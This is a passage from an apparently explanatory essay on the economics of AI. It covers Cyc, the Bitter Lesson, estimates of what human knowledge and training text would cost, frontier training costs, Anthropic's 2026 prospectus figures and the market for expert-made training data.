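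Cyc's customers included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, which also quotes a former team member who credits Cyc with lasting ideas about representing context and reasoning at scale. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how the clinic's doctors could type a request for patients with a certain complication and get a list with reasons. Lenat later said that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system before the project began. If that is accurate, the cost of entering general knowledge was spread over many uses, as he had hoped. But the known applications resemble ordinary expert systems and database tools, and Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc.

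### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, gives a more general reason to expect projects like Cyc to lose. Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the study of how programs learn by trial and error. He argues from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation eventually win by a large margin, ultimately because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers tend to plan as if their computers will never improve, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical project takes, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* recalls his example of computer chess, where brute-force search on special hardware beat programs built on human understanding of the game.

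This affected Cyc more than most projects because Cyc ran for so long. At the rates in the last section, calculation per dollar improved by a factor of about three million between 1984 and 2022, but Cyc's method could turn almost none of that improvement into knowledge. Language models could make use of it because a larger computer lets a developer train a larger model on more text.

Sutton's argument is weaker if read as saying that human knowledge doesn't matter, because language models learned much of their common sense from text that people wrote, mostly at no cost to the developers. It applies best to paying specialists to translate knowledge into a notation that only one program uses.

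### The case for hand-built knowledge

Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc for its reliability. They argue that training makes a language model's answers plausible but not necessarily correct. ChatGPT gave one doctor a reference to a convincing journal article that did not exist. When Lenat and Marcus tested it, it stated that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Cyc can show each step of an argument and the source of every rule in it. They also argue that text omits some common sense, since nobody bothers to write, for example, that people believe cats can breathe.

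Cyc's arguments can fail too, because its rules are usually but not always true. If an argument has a hundred steps and each independently holds 99% of the time, all of them hold only 37% of the time. Lenat and Marcus concede that long arguments can go wrong, and Cyc partly compensates by weighing the arguments for and against each answer. A user can at least find the faulty step. But outsiders cannot tell how often Cyc is right, because it has no published results on the public tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. In 2015, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis complained that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of it.

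The examples are dated. The Romeo mistake came from a 2023 chatbot and is weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026, which have acquired far more common sense from text and computation than Lenat thought possible. Developers can also train models for correctness without writing axioms, by post-training them on tasks with checkable results. This works less well for medical or legal judgements, which can't be checked automatically. Models still invent facts, and the explanation a model writes may not match the computation behind its answer. There is therefore still a case for reasoning that people can audit, but Cyc has not been shown to provide it across anything like the range of questions that language models handle.

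Lenat and Marcus want to combine Cyc with language models rather than replace the models. Their best evidence comes from medical research. Statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases were extremely noisy, so Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. The chain often predicted something else, such as a slightly raised vitamin D level, that researchers could check in the patients' records. Lenat and Marcus don't say how many of the explanations held up.

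They also suggest that a language model could translate ordinary text into Cyc's logic, with Cyc correcting the result. When the team asked GPT-3, a 2020 model, to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris, it mistakenly made the date the thing that did the touching. Newer models would probably do much better. Computers would then do the writing that took Cyc's staff four decades, and the labour saved would depend on how much checking people still had to do.

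## What it would cost to pay people for what they know

Cyc's staff wrote down 30 million statements, only a small part of what people know, for about $200 million. Two calculations price much larger bodies of knowledge by taking the time needed to put them into words and multiplying it by an hourly wage. Matt Mahoney, a retired data-compression researcher according to *Matt Mahoney's Home Page*, priced everything in people's heads. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, priced the text that large language models (LLMs) have learned from.

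### Everything people know

Mahoney estimated the cost of building AI that could do all the world's paid work in *A Proposed Design for Distributed Artificial General Intelligence* (2008), and returned to the estimate in *The Cost of AI* (about 2013). He split the cost into hardware, software and human knowledge, and argued that knowledge becomes the main cost as hardware gets cheaper.

Software is a small part of the total. Mahoney uses the human genome to estimate how much design a mind needs before it learns anything. The genome holds about 6 billion bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), which he equates with 300 million lines of code. He estimates that each programmer has written about 10 lines a day since 1950. At that pace, the code would take about 120,000 person-years to write and, at Cyc's $100,000 per person-year, would cost $12 billion.

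The cost of paying someone for everything they know depends on how much they remember. In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer gave estimates of around 10^9 bits, based on measurements of how fast people take in and forget information and on how much they need to know to do what they do. At 5 bits a second, a person would need 200 million seconds to pass on all of it. That is about 56,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work, and would cost about $280,000 at $5 an hour.

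Five bits a second is roughly a good typing speed. Mahoney (2006), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, cites Claude Shannon's estimate that written English carries only about one bit per character, because a reader can often guess the next letter. A word and the space after it take about six characters, so 5 bits a second is about 50 words a minute. Cyc's staff were far slower, at about eight minutes per assertion, because they had to translate what they knew into logic. An estimate based on 5 bits a second therefore assumes a machine that can learn from ordinary language. No such machine existed in 2008, but language models have since made the assumption much more reasonable.

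### How much of it people share

Multiplying $280,000 by the world's population would pay for the same knowledge many times over, since a machine needs to hear only once that animals have heads. If *k* people know a given fact, each of them should count for only 1/*k* of it:

distinct knowledge = number of people × 10^9 bits × average of 1/*k*

When a million people know a fact, each of them adds almost nothing to this average by knowing it. Nearly all of the total comes from knowledge that only one or a few people have. The table is based on the assumptions that there are 8 billion people and that everything a person knows is either common to nearly everyone or unique to that person.

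| Share held in common | Distinct bits | Hours per person | Total cost at $5 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 × 10^18 | 56,000 | $2.2 quadrillion |
| 90% | 8 × 10^17 | 5,600 | $220 trillion |
| 99% | 8 × 10^16 | 560 | $22 trillion |
| 99.9% | 8 × 10^15 | 56 | $2.2 trillion |

The share matters far more than the wage and is much harder to measure. The two kinds of knowledge also aren't interchangeable. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model in which a successful decision requires both general knowledge that a community shares and knowledge of the individual's own circumstances. A machine with only the general knowledge would still lack the other kind it needs.

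Mahoney estimated that automating all human labour would cost about $1 quadrillion. He compared this with the $87 trillion he estimated people worldwide earned in 2019 for work machines couldn't do. On those figures, the investment would pay for itself in about 12 years, before interest.

Whether knowledge already costs more than hardware depends on how much computing a mind needs. In 2008 Mahoney estimated that the human brain performs about 10^16 operations a second. If each operation counts as one FLOP, matching one brain takes about 25 H100s running at 40% of their peak, which cost about $650,000 at the 2025 price. That is more than the $280,000 it would cost to pay for everything one person knows. If price-performance improves by 49% a year, the hardware will cost less than $280,000 in about two years. But if people hold 99% of their knowledge in common, paying for the remaining 1% costs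 only $2,800 per person, and the hardware would take about 14 years to fall to that price.

Mahoney also guessed that modelling language alone might take only 10^13 operations a second. The hardware would then cost $650 per person, and knowledge would already be the larger expense in the first three rows of the table. His argument about the direction of change holds under either estimate, as long as hardware keeps getting cheaper and wages don't. Knowledge could have overtaken hardware as the larger expense already, or it might not do so until well into the 2030s.

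### The text that models learned from

Kandpal and Raffel had an easier quantity to measure, because developers often disclose how much text they use. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimated each dataset's replacement cost, meaning what it would cost to pay people to produce an equally large one from scratch. They ignored the quality of the text and assumed that people write 30 words a minute, with no time for thought, research or editing. For the wage they took $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. A word then costs:

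$3.85 ÷ (30 × 60) = about 0.21 cents

At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost $150 and the 40 million words of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560. The encyclopedia's fifteenth edition actually cost $32 million before printing, nearly 400 times as much. Kandpal and Raffel chose low figures so that their conclusion would still hold with more realistic ones.

Even so, they estimated that the text would cost more than the training for every model they studied. They put the ratio of text cost to training cost at 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was unusually cheap to train. The second figure is well above the range of 10 to 1,000 that they give as usual. Because they price every word the same, the ratio depends only on the number of words per dollar of training, so cheaper training raises it even if the text stays the same.

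The two costs have grown at similar rates. Kandpal and Raffel cite estimates that datasets double in size every eight months and that the cost of training a leading model doubles every nine. At those rates, the ratio of data cost to training cost rises by about 12% a year.

The price of knowledge is also similar in both calculations. At six bits a word, Kandpal and Raffel's price is about 0.036 cents a bit, compared with 0.028 cents at 5 bits a second and $5 an hour. Their totals are smaller because they price far fewer bits. They value several recent datasets at over $10 billion, which would buy about 4.7 trillion words, or 28 trillion bits, at their price. The 99% row of the table contains nearly 3,000 times as many bits.

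### Why developers paid so little

Developers got most of this text for almost nothing because people had already written it for other reasons, such as to sell novels or answer other programmers' questions. Users of the programming site Stack Overflow wrote about 60,000 posts a week in 2022, according to *tipping points for content ecosystems*. If each post took a programmer 15 minutes, at $50 an hour, a year of posts would have cost about $39 million to commission. Copying them costs almost nothing and leaves the originals available to everyone else.

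Replacement cost is therefore a poor guide to what developers had to spend. Kandpal and Raffel use it to argue about what developers *should* spend, on the grounds that developers build lucrative products from other people's work. They also present the opposing view, in which a software engineer owes nothing to the blogger whose post taught them a programming language, even if learning it led to a promotion. Defenders of free training see a model as a similar learner that turns its sources into something new. One difference is that a single company can use everyone's writing at once and sell a product that competes with the writers.

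Kandpal and Raffel also count only the amortised cost of each model's hardware, but the full cost of its dataset. Text doesn't wear out, and developers reuse much of it in later models. If ten models shared a dataset, splitting its cost equally would cut the ratio tenfold. The training costs also include staff for only some of the models and leave out the experiments before the final run. If the final run used only a tenth of the research compute, as one estimate cited earlier suggests for OpenAI in 2024, including the rest would lower GPT-4's ratio from 300 to about 30. Both adjustments together would lower it to 3, though using Britannica's actual cost per word would raise it again, to more than 1,000.

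A developer who had to pay for every word would also buy fewer words. Kandpal and Raffel cite an experiment in which models trained on the same text four times performed almost as well as models trained only on fresh text. Repeating text this way could cut the purchase by three quarters. The developer could also discard weak text, or spend more on computation to train a larger model on less text. The replacement cost of a model's training text is therefore higher than what a sensible buyer would have spent at the same price per word.

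Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of the datasets with the annual revenues of ten organisations. The text would have cost eight of them more than a tenth of their revenue, and three of them more than all of it. Those figures stop in 2024, and the largest developers have grown a great deal since. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly enough on compute and infrastructure to pay for a dataset worth $10 billion at their rates. A university or a new company could not have paid anything close to that. A duty to pay for all training text would therefore entrench the largest companies, an objection that Kandpal and Raffel acknowledge. They suggest royalties as a partial remedy, because a small developer would then owe money only as its model earned some.

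### Where the free supply ends

The supply of free text is limited. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), by Villalobos, Ho, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimates that the usable stock of public text written by people is about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three quarters of an English word. The estimate discounts poor text and allows for some repetition. The paper projects that developers will be training on the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

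Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. If datasets kept doubling every eight months, they would reach 300 trillion during 2027. Developers can postpone that date by growing their datasets more slowly, and they can add recordings, private documents or text written by models. But they would have to generate or negotiate for much of that material, so it would not be free the way the public web was.

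Owners of text have also begun to withhold it. More and more websites use a robots.txt file to ask AI developers' programs not to copy their pages, though Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that some developers routinely ignore the request. Openly licensed text is a partial substitute. Collections of it range from hundreds of billions to trillions of words, but their mix of subjects and styles differs greatly from the web's.

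Large owners of text can withhold it and sell access. The publishers Wiley and Vox Media, the magazine *The Atlantic* and the discussion site Reddit have all signed licensing deals with AI companies. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year. That is under 1% of the price of a $10 billion dataset, and the money goes to Reddit rather than to the people who wrote the posts. Paying individual writers would be much harder, because most web pages don't give the author's name in a form that a program can read. Measuring how much each text contributed to a model would also take a lot of computation, because the exact method is to remove the text and train the model again.

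In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This came to about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, twenty times what Kandpal and Raffel would pay for a 70,000-word novel. At that rate, their $10 billion dataset would cost about $200 billion.

But the settlement was compensation for piracy, not a fee for training. Judge William Alsup had ruled that June that training a model on books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books in bulk and scanning them. Under that ruling, a developer can lawfully train on a book for the price of one copy plus the scanning, far less than either the replacement cost or the settlement. Other courts could decide differently.

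The flow of new writing may shrink too, since it depends partly on how many people visit the sites where it is posted. *Tipping points for content ecosystems* assumes, for illustration, that one visitor in a hundred contributes something and that one contribution in a hundred is especially good, so each especially good document requires 10,000 visits. If people take their questions to a chatbot instead, a site loses visits and some of the writing that future models could learn from. Developers might then have to pay for answers that people used to publish unprompted, at a price much closer to replacement cost.

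### Does a machine need all of it?

Epoch AI's central estimate is that all public text totals about 225 trillion words, or 1.4 × 10^15 bits. That is less than 2% of the distinct knowledge in the 99% row of the table, and the top of the estimate's range is less than 6%. Frontier models have learned to do a wide range of skilled work mostly from part of this text, so either people share far more than 99% of their knowledge or much of the knowledge that isn't in public text isn't needed for work.

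Much of the billion bits Landauer estimated to be in a person's memory must consist of things such as the faces of relatives and the layout of a childhood home, which no employer would pay for. Many people also do nearly the same job, so a machine that has learned from one office how to process insurance claims needs to learn only what the next office does differently.

Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* argues that most important tasks depend on knowledge at least as much as on computing power. A chess program can always improve with more computation because the rules are simple and both players see the whole board. But in running an organisation, one piece of knowledge cannot replace another, and no amount of computation will reveal which of a firm's customers pay late if nobody has recorded it. This supports Mahoney's decision to price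 knowledge separately from hardware, but not his assumption that a machine must have nearly all of that knowledge.

New employees offer a rough check on how much knowledge a machine would need. They arrive with what school, training and earlier jobs have taught them, but without their predecessor's memory, and many become useful within a few months. At 5 bits a second, explaining a job for 560 hours, or 14 working weeks, would transfer about 10 million bits, the 1% of unique knowledge in the table's third row. That seems more than enough for many jobs.

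Suppose the world's work consisted of a million distinct jobs, and a developer paid one person per job $50 an hour for 560 hours to explain it. The bill would be $28 billion, about a thousandth of a percent of the $2.2 quadrillion in the table's first row. The number of jobs is a guess, and some skills can't be conveyed in words. The calculation also leaves out knowledge specific to each workplace. Employers would have to supply that when they put the system to work, much as they do for new staff, so its cost would fall mostly on the system's users rather than on the developer.

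## What frontier models cost to build: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's accounts

Developers got most of their training text for free, so they mainly pay for computing and salaries. They rarely publish the cost of a particular model, so outsiders estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the training run and the research paper's author list, or work back from the accounts of companies that offer shares to the public.

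### Three ways to price a model

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) builds on earlier estimates based on cloud rental rates and adds a detailed account of hardware, energy and research staff costs. It uses three methods to price 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at release.

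Their hardware method charges a training run for the value its machines lose while it lasts, plus electricity. They assumed that a chip loses 28% of its value a year, because newer chips do more calculation for the same money. The charge for each chip is then:

amortised cost = value at the start of the run × (hours used ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chip is losing value when the run starts. This rate is higher than the 28% lost over a full year because the loss shrinks as the value falls. A $10,000 chip bought a year before the run is worth $7,240 when the run starts, so 100 days of its time cost about $640.

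The rental method multiplies the hours of chip time by a cloud company's hourly price. Its estimates were about twice as high on average. Cottier and colleagues consider them too high for frontier developers, which usually own their machines or negotiate private rates.

The cost of a frontier training run rose 2.4-fold a year from 2016 by the hardware method (90% confidence interval: 2.0 to 2.9) and 2.5-fold by the rental method. Epoch AI had earlier found growth of only 1.6-fold a year for the very largest systems, but a few early outliers had flattened that trend. The main uncertainty is the cost of Google's TPUs, accelerators that have no market price because Google doesn't sell them. Excluding the models trained on TPUs raises growth by the hardware method to nearly threefold a year.

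The final training run cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, as calculated by the hardware method. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

The development method adds the cost of research staff and of computing for experiments and failed attempts. This method needs much more information, so Cottier and colleagues applied it to only four models: GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, GPT-3, and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3.

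| | Final training run, average of frontier models | Whole development, range over four models |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | 44% | about 23–29% |
| Rest of the servers | 29% | 15–22% |
| Network between servers | 17% | 9–13% |
| Electricity | 9% | 2–6% |
| Research staff, including equity | not counted | 29–49% |

The range for accelerator chips in the last column is the hardware total of 47% to 64% minus the shares for servers and network. By these estimates, staff cost at least as much as the chips did.

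### What the staff share depends on

The staff cost estimates are uncertain because they depend on how much time each contributor spent on the model. For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues started from the 284 people OpenAI credited and assumed they typically spent 20% of their time on it, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%. They put typical pay at $330,000 a year, including taxes and benefits. With these typical values, the contributors equal 57 full-time staff and cost about $19 million a year. If they spent 80% of their time on the model, the cost would be $75 million a year.

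Gemini Ultra's staff share, 49%, is the highest of the four, and Cottier and colleagues suspect it is too high. Google credited 941 people, many of whom probably did very little on the model. Google also pays less for its own TPUs than other developers pay for accelerators, which lowers the hardware cost and raises the staff share.

Excluding equity, the part of pay that comes as shares in the company, lowers the staff share of the cost from between 29% and 49% to between 19% and 33%. Whether to count equity depends on whether the estimate is meant to measure cash spending or the full cost. Equity uses no cash, so a start-up can hire people it couldn't otherwise afford. But it reduces existing shareholders' ownership of the company, and researchers who could get equity elsewhere won't work without it.

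How hardware is counted matters even more. Cottier and colleagues put the cost of the hardware time used over GPT-4's whole development at about $90 million, which implies a staff cost of roughly $40 million to $90 million. The machines for the final run cost $800 million to buy. If OpenAI had bought them for this one model and thrown them away afterwards, staff would have made up only 5% to 10% of the total. The amortised figure is the right measure of the hardware GPT-4 used up, while the purchase price is closer to what a newcomer without a cloud contract would have to raise.

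Cottier and colleagues also assumed that the total compute used to develop a model was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run. The estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final runs implies a factor of ten, though that figure also includes research that never led to a model. If the true factor was nearer to ten, hardware's share of the cost was larger than the table shows.

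The staff share hardly changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million and the number of credited contributors rose from 25 to 284. If the share stays stable while hardware gets cheaper relative to labour, the rule in the first section implies an elasticity of substitution near 1. Two models are far too few to establish that, and Cottier and colleagues warn against projecting the share onto later models.

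### The accounts of three companies

Company accounts avoid much of this guesswork because they include every experiment and every salary. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish theirs when they listed their shares in January 2026. Epoch AI sorted their spending by purpose and added an estimate for Anthropic based on press reports.

| | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 (estimate) |
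|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million | $4.5 billion |
| Expenses | $314 million | $312 million | $9.7 billion |
| Research compute | 45% | 59% | 42% |
| Compute for serving users | 12% | 3% | 28% |
| Staff | 15% | 23% | 30%, with other costs |
| Other | 27% | 15% | – |

Z.ai spent nearly seven times its revenue on research compute alone. Staff made up 25% of combined spending on staff and research compute at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, just below the range that Cottier and colleagues found. Lower Chinese salaries may be one reason.

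Anthropic's own figures have since replaced Epoch AI's estimate. The company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to the Reuters report in Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*. Compute's share was 58%, compared with the 70% implied by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI came within about half a billion dollars on compute but underestimated other costs by $2.4 billion, possibly because the press reports it used left out equity pay or the $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

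### Compute's share of Anthropic's costs

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public, as Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. A week later it added third-quarter results in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its operating costs equal its revenue plus its operating loss. With the half-year figures in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, that gives:

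first half of 2025: $1.163 billion + $2.135 billion = $3.30 billion

first half of 2026: $16.286 billion + $0.693 billion = $16.98 billion

The $80.7 billion net loss in that headline is a poor measure of the cost of AI. About $72 billion of it is an accounting charge that arose because investors hold notes they can exchange for shares, and those shares rose in value.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
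|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $3.4 billion | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating costs | $3.3 billion | $9.4 billion | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $5.0 billion | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute's share of costs | 71% | 53% | 53% | 56% |

The columns for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus the first-half figures. Most of the fall in compute's share had happened by then. The copyright settlement, which Anthropic agreed to pay in September 2025, may explain part of the fall. If Anthropic booked the whole $1.5 billion in the second half, compute made up 64% of its other costs in that period.

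The compute bill has grown much faster than the cost of a single training run. Sacra, a research firm, puts it at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times as much as a year earlier. A company's bill also covers experiments, work on several models at once and the computing used to serve customers.

Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion, or 66% of its compute bill, on training, research and its own use of Claude in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Claude now writes most of the company's code. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of the bill, down from 44% a year earlier, and free use of Claude took at most another 7%.

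If a tenth of that $5.9 billion went into final training runs, as in the estimate for OpenAI, those runs cost about $600 million in half a year. Extending the 2.4-fold trend gives about $700 million for the most expensive single run in mid-2026. The closeness of these figures gives the trend some support, but the comparison is rough because neither the fraction nor the number of runs is public.

### What grew faster than compute

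Anthropic's total costs grew fivefold between the two half-years, while its compute bill grew 3.8-fold. Its sales, marketing and partnership costs rose from $120 million to $3.2 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs*. Apart from these and compute, its costs were mainly staff pay.

| Share of operating costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
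|---|---|---|
| Compute for paying customers | 31% | 14% |
| All other compute | 40% | 39% |
| Sales, marketing and partner fees | 4% | 19% |
| Everything else, including most staff | 26% | 28% |

Nearly all of the fall was in compute for paying customers. The cost of serving them grew 2.3-fold while revenue grew 14-fold. The share of revenue spent on all other compute, most of it for building models, barely changed.

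Partner fees, none of which paid for building a model, rose by $2.7 billion, mostly because Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Claude to their own cloud customers and keep part of the price. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts everything these customers pay as revenue and then records the cloud company's part as a cost. OpenAI counts only its own part of what Microsoft's cloud customers pay. If Anthropic had done the same, its operating costs would have been about $14.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and compute would have made up 63% of them. About half of the fall in compute's share from 71% to 53% therefore comes from how Anthropic records these fees.

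Staff pay is harder to estimate because press reports on the prospectus don't divide research spending into compute, staff and data. "Everything else", which includes pay, offices, lawyers and any data Anthropic bought, came to about $0.85 billion in the first half of 2025 and $4.8 billion in the first half of 2026. The true amounts could be up to $0.1 billion and $0.6 billion higher, because some of the computing for free users may also appear under marketing.

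This remainder grew almost sixfold, faster than compute. Headcount grew by only about 170% in the year to September, to 5,300, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Either the average employee became much more expensive or Anthropic spent far more on the other items. Equity is a likely cause, because shares granted at a higher valuation cost the company more. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports a half-year operating profit of $1.62 billion before equity pay and several other non-cash charges. The official result was a loss of $693 million, so the charges left out came to $2.3 billion, and equity pay was at most that much. Without those charges, compute would have been 61% of costs.

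The useful comparison for the cost of building models is between "all other compute" and "everything else". "Everything else" was 39% of the two combined in the first half of 2025 and 42% a year later. Both shares are within the 29% to 49% that Cottier and colleagues found for staff on much smaller projects, although Anthropic's figures also include overheads. The shares also depend on Anthropic renting nearly all its machines. If owning them cost half as much as renting, which was the average gap between the hardware and rental methods, staff and overheads would make up about 60%.

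### Why the falling share doesn't mean compute is plentiful

Anthropic says in the prospectus that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". It also warned that it had needed more computing than some cloud companies were willing to provide, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics confidential IPO filing reveals USD 80.7 billion H1 loss*.

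A compute shortage can itself hold down the cost share. Anthropic orders most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the amount it could use in early 2026 depended largely on orders from late 2024 and early 2025. When demand jumped, revenue and partner fees rose too, but the compute bill couldn't rise nearly as much. Revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. More efficient models account for some of that increase, and Tom's Hardware suggests that a lack of supply does too.

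Anthropic was not limited by money, since it held well over $100 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, many times its half-year compute bill.

The third quarter is a rough test because Anthropic could then get more capacity at short notice. Its compute bill rose 77% from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts short-term purchases at about half of the bill. Short-term capacity usually costs more per unit, and a company with enough computing would have little reason to pay extra for more. Compute rose to 56% of costs, or 64% excluding a charge of about $2 billion for matching charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion rather than the operating loss in Rijo's headline.

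Higher prices probably explain part of the larger bill. Rental prices for AI chips rose through 2026, and Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* suggests that temporary discounts from one supplier, SpaceXAI, had run out. The increase in the bill therefore doesn't measure how much more computing power Anthropic got.

A company about to sell shares would also rather report a shortage of computing than a shortage of customers. But the way Anthropic divides its compute is another sign that it values extra computing highly. It runs all its work on one shared pool of machines, so it could have served more customers by doing less research. Each dollar spent on compute for paying customers brought in nearly $7 of revenue in the first half of 2026, yet Anthropic kept about two thirds of its compute for training, research and internal use. The next dollar would have brought in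 less than the average, since the keenest customers were probably already buying. Even so, Anthropic seems to have thought research compute was worth giving up a good deal of revenue.

### Buying compute years ahead

Anthropic has responded to the shortage by ordering far more compute than it uses today. The November amendment lists $895.4 billion in contractual obligations, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Anthropic may owe another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements with no fixed amount, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. By 12 November the $895.4 billion had grown to $900.9 billion, according to Mint, with about half due by the end of 2030.

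These are promises to pay over many years, so comparing the total with a single year's revenue is misleading. Tom's Hardware spread the five largest contracts over their terms and got an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $68 billion a year. If its other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, about $31 billion a year, compute would make up 77% of its total costs, more than in early 2025. The other costs will surely grow, but they would have to reach about $80 billion a year to keep compute's share at 56%.

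Anthropic could avoid some of this spending. Either side can end its contract with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. That contract accounts for about $37 billion of the $103 billion a year. Anthropic cannot end the other four contracts this way. It owes at least $114.5 billion to Google by 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by 2033, whether or not it uses the machines. It also owes the chip company Broadcom about $161 billion in rent for TPUs. Tully estimates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of its major contracts by value.

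The contracts also determine who pays for the hardware up front. Anthropic's own capital spending was only $482 million in the first half of 2026, because its suppliers bought nearly all the machines. It has begun buying chips itself for some data centres that other companies run. Lenders finance much of the rest. In one arrangement, a company created for the purpose borrows to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while Broadcom promises to cover the debt if necessary. The first such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion on the day Anthropic filed its prospectus.

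Some suppliers are also investors. Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more on certain conditions. Anthropic pays part of that money back to them for computing. Such deals let a company without its own data centres build frontier models, as long as suppliers and lenders believe its revenue will keep growing. A smaller developer with equally good researchers would struggle to get the same terms.

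Demand may grow more slowly than Anthropic assumed when it placed its orders. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* calculates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the commitments to pay off, and suggests that demand for Anthropic's products may be close to saturation. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. If it slows much further, Anthropic could end up with more computing capacity than it can sell or afford to use for research. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in early 2026 that a company buying capacity for tenfold annual growth would go bankrupt if it grew only fivefold.

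## The market for expert-made training data

Developers' research costs include what they pay outside experts to teach their models, but Anthropic's published figures don't show that amount separately. The suppliers' prices and revenues give some idea of it. Developers have moved from buying judgements that anyone could make in seconds to buying hours of work from lawyers, doctors and programmers.

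### From labels to demonstrations

AlexNet, the image-recognition system of 2012, learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building in 2007. Li first considered paying students $10 an hour to find and label the pictures, but calculated that this would take 90 years. Her team instead used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for cents at a time. Workers read a definition, such as that of a Burmese cat, and clicked on the pictures that matched it. Several workers judged each picture, and the team collected more votes in categories that people found hard to tell apart. Almost 50,000 workers sorted nearly a billion candidate pictures, and the team kept about 15 million.

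Language models needed longer training examples. GPT-3, released in 2020, could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had passed a screening test. The contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, and for about 33,000 other prompts they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, then used its scores to train the first.

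The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The extra training for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. At least for following instructions, a small amount of human teaching had replaced much more computation.

### Lawyers, doctors and programmers

As models improved, developers needed people with enough expertise to find the models' mistakes. Mercor, which began in 2023 as an AI hiring tool, now pays doctors, lawyers, writers and researchers with doctorates to grade models' answers. Other contractors write problems with known answers, or rubrics that list what a good answer must contain. More of this work now supports reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*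 (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning made up over half of the training work at Scale AI, another supplier, by February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier.

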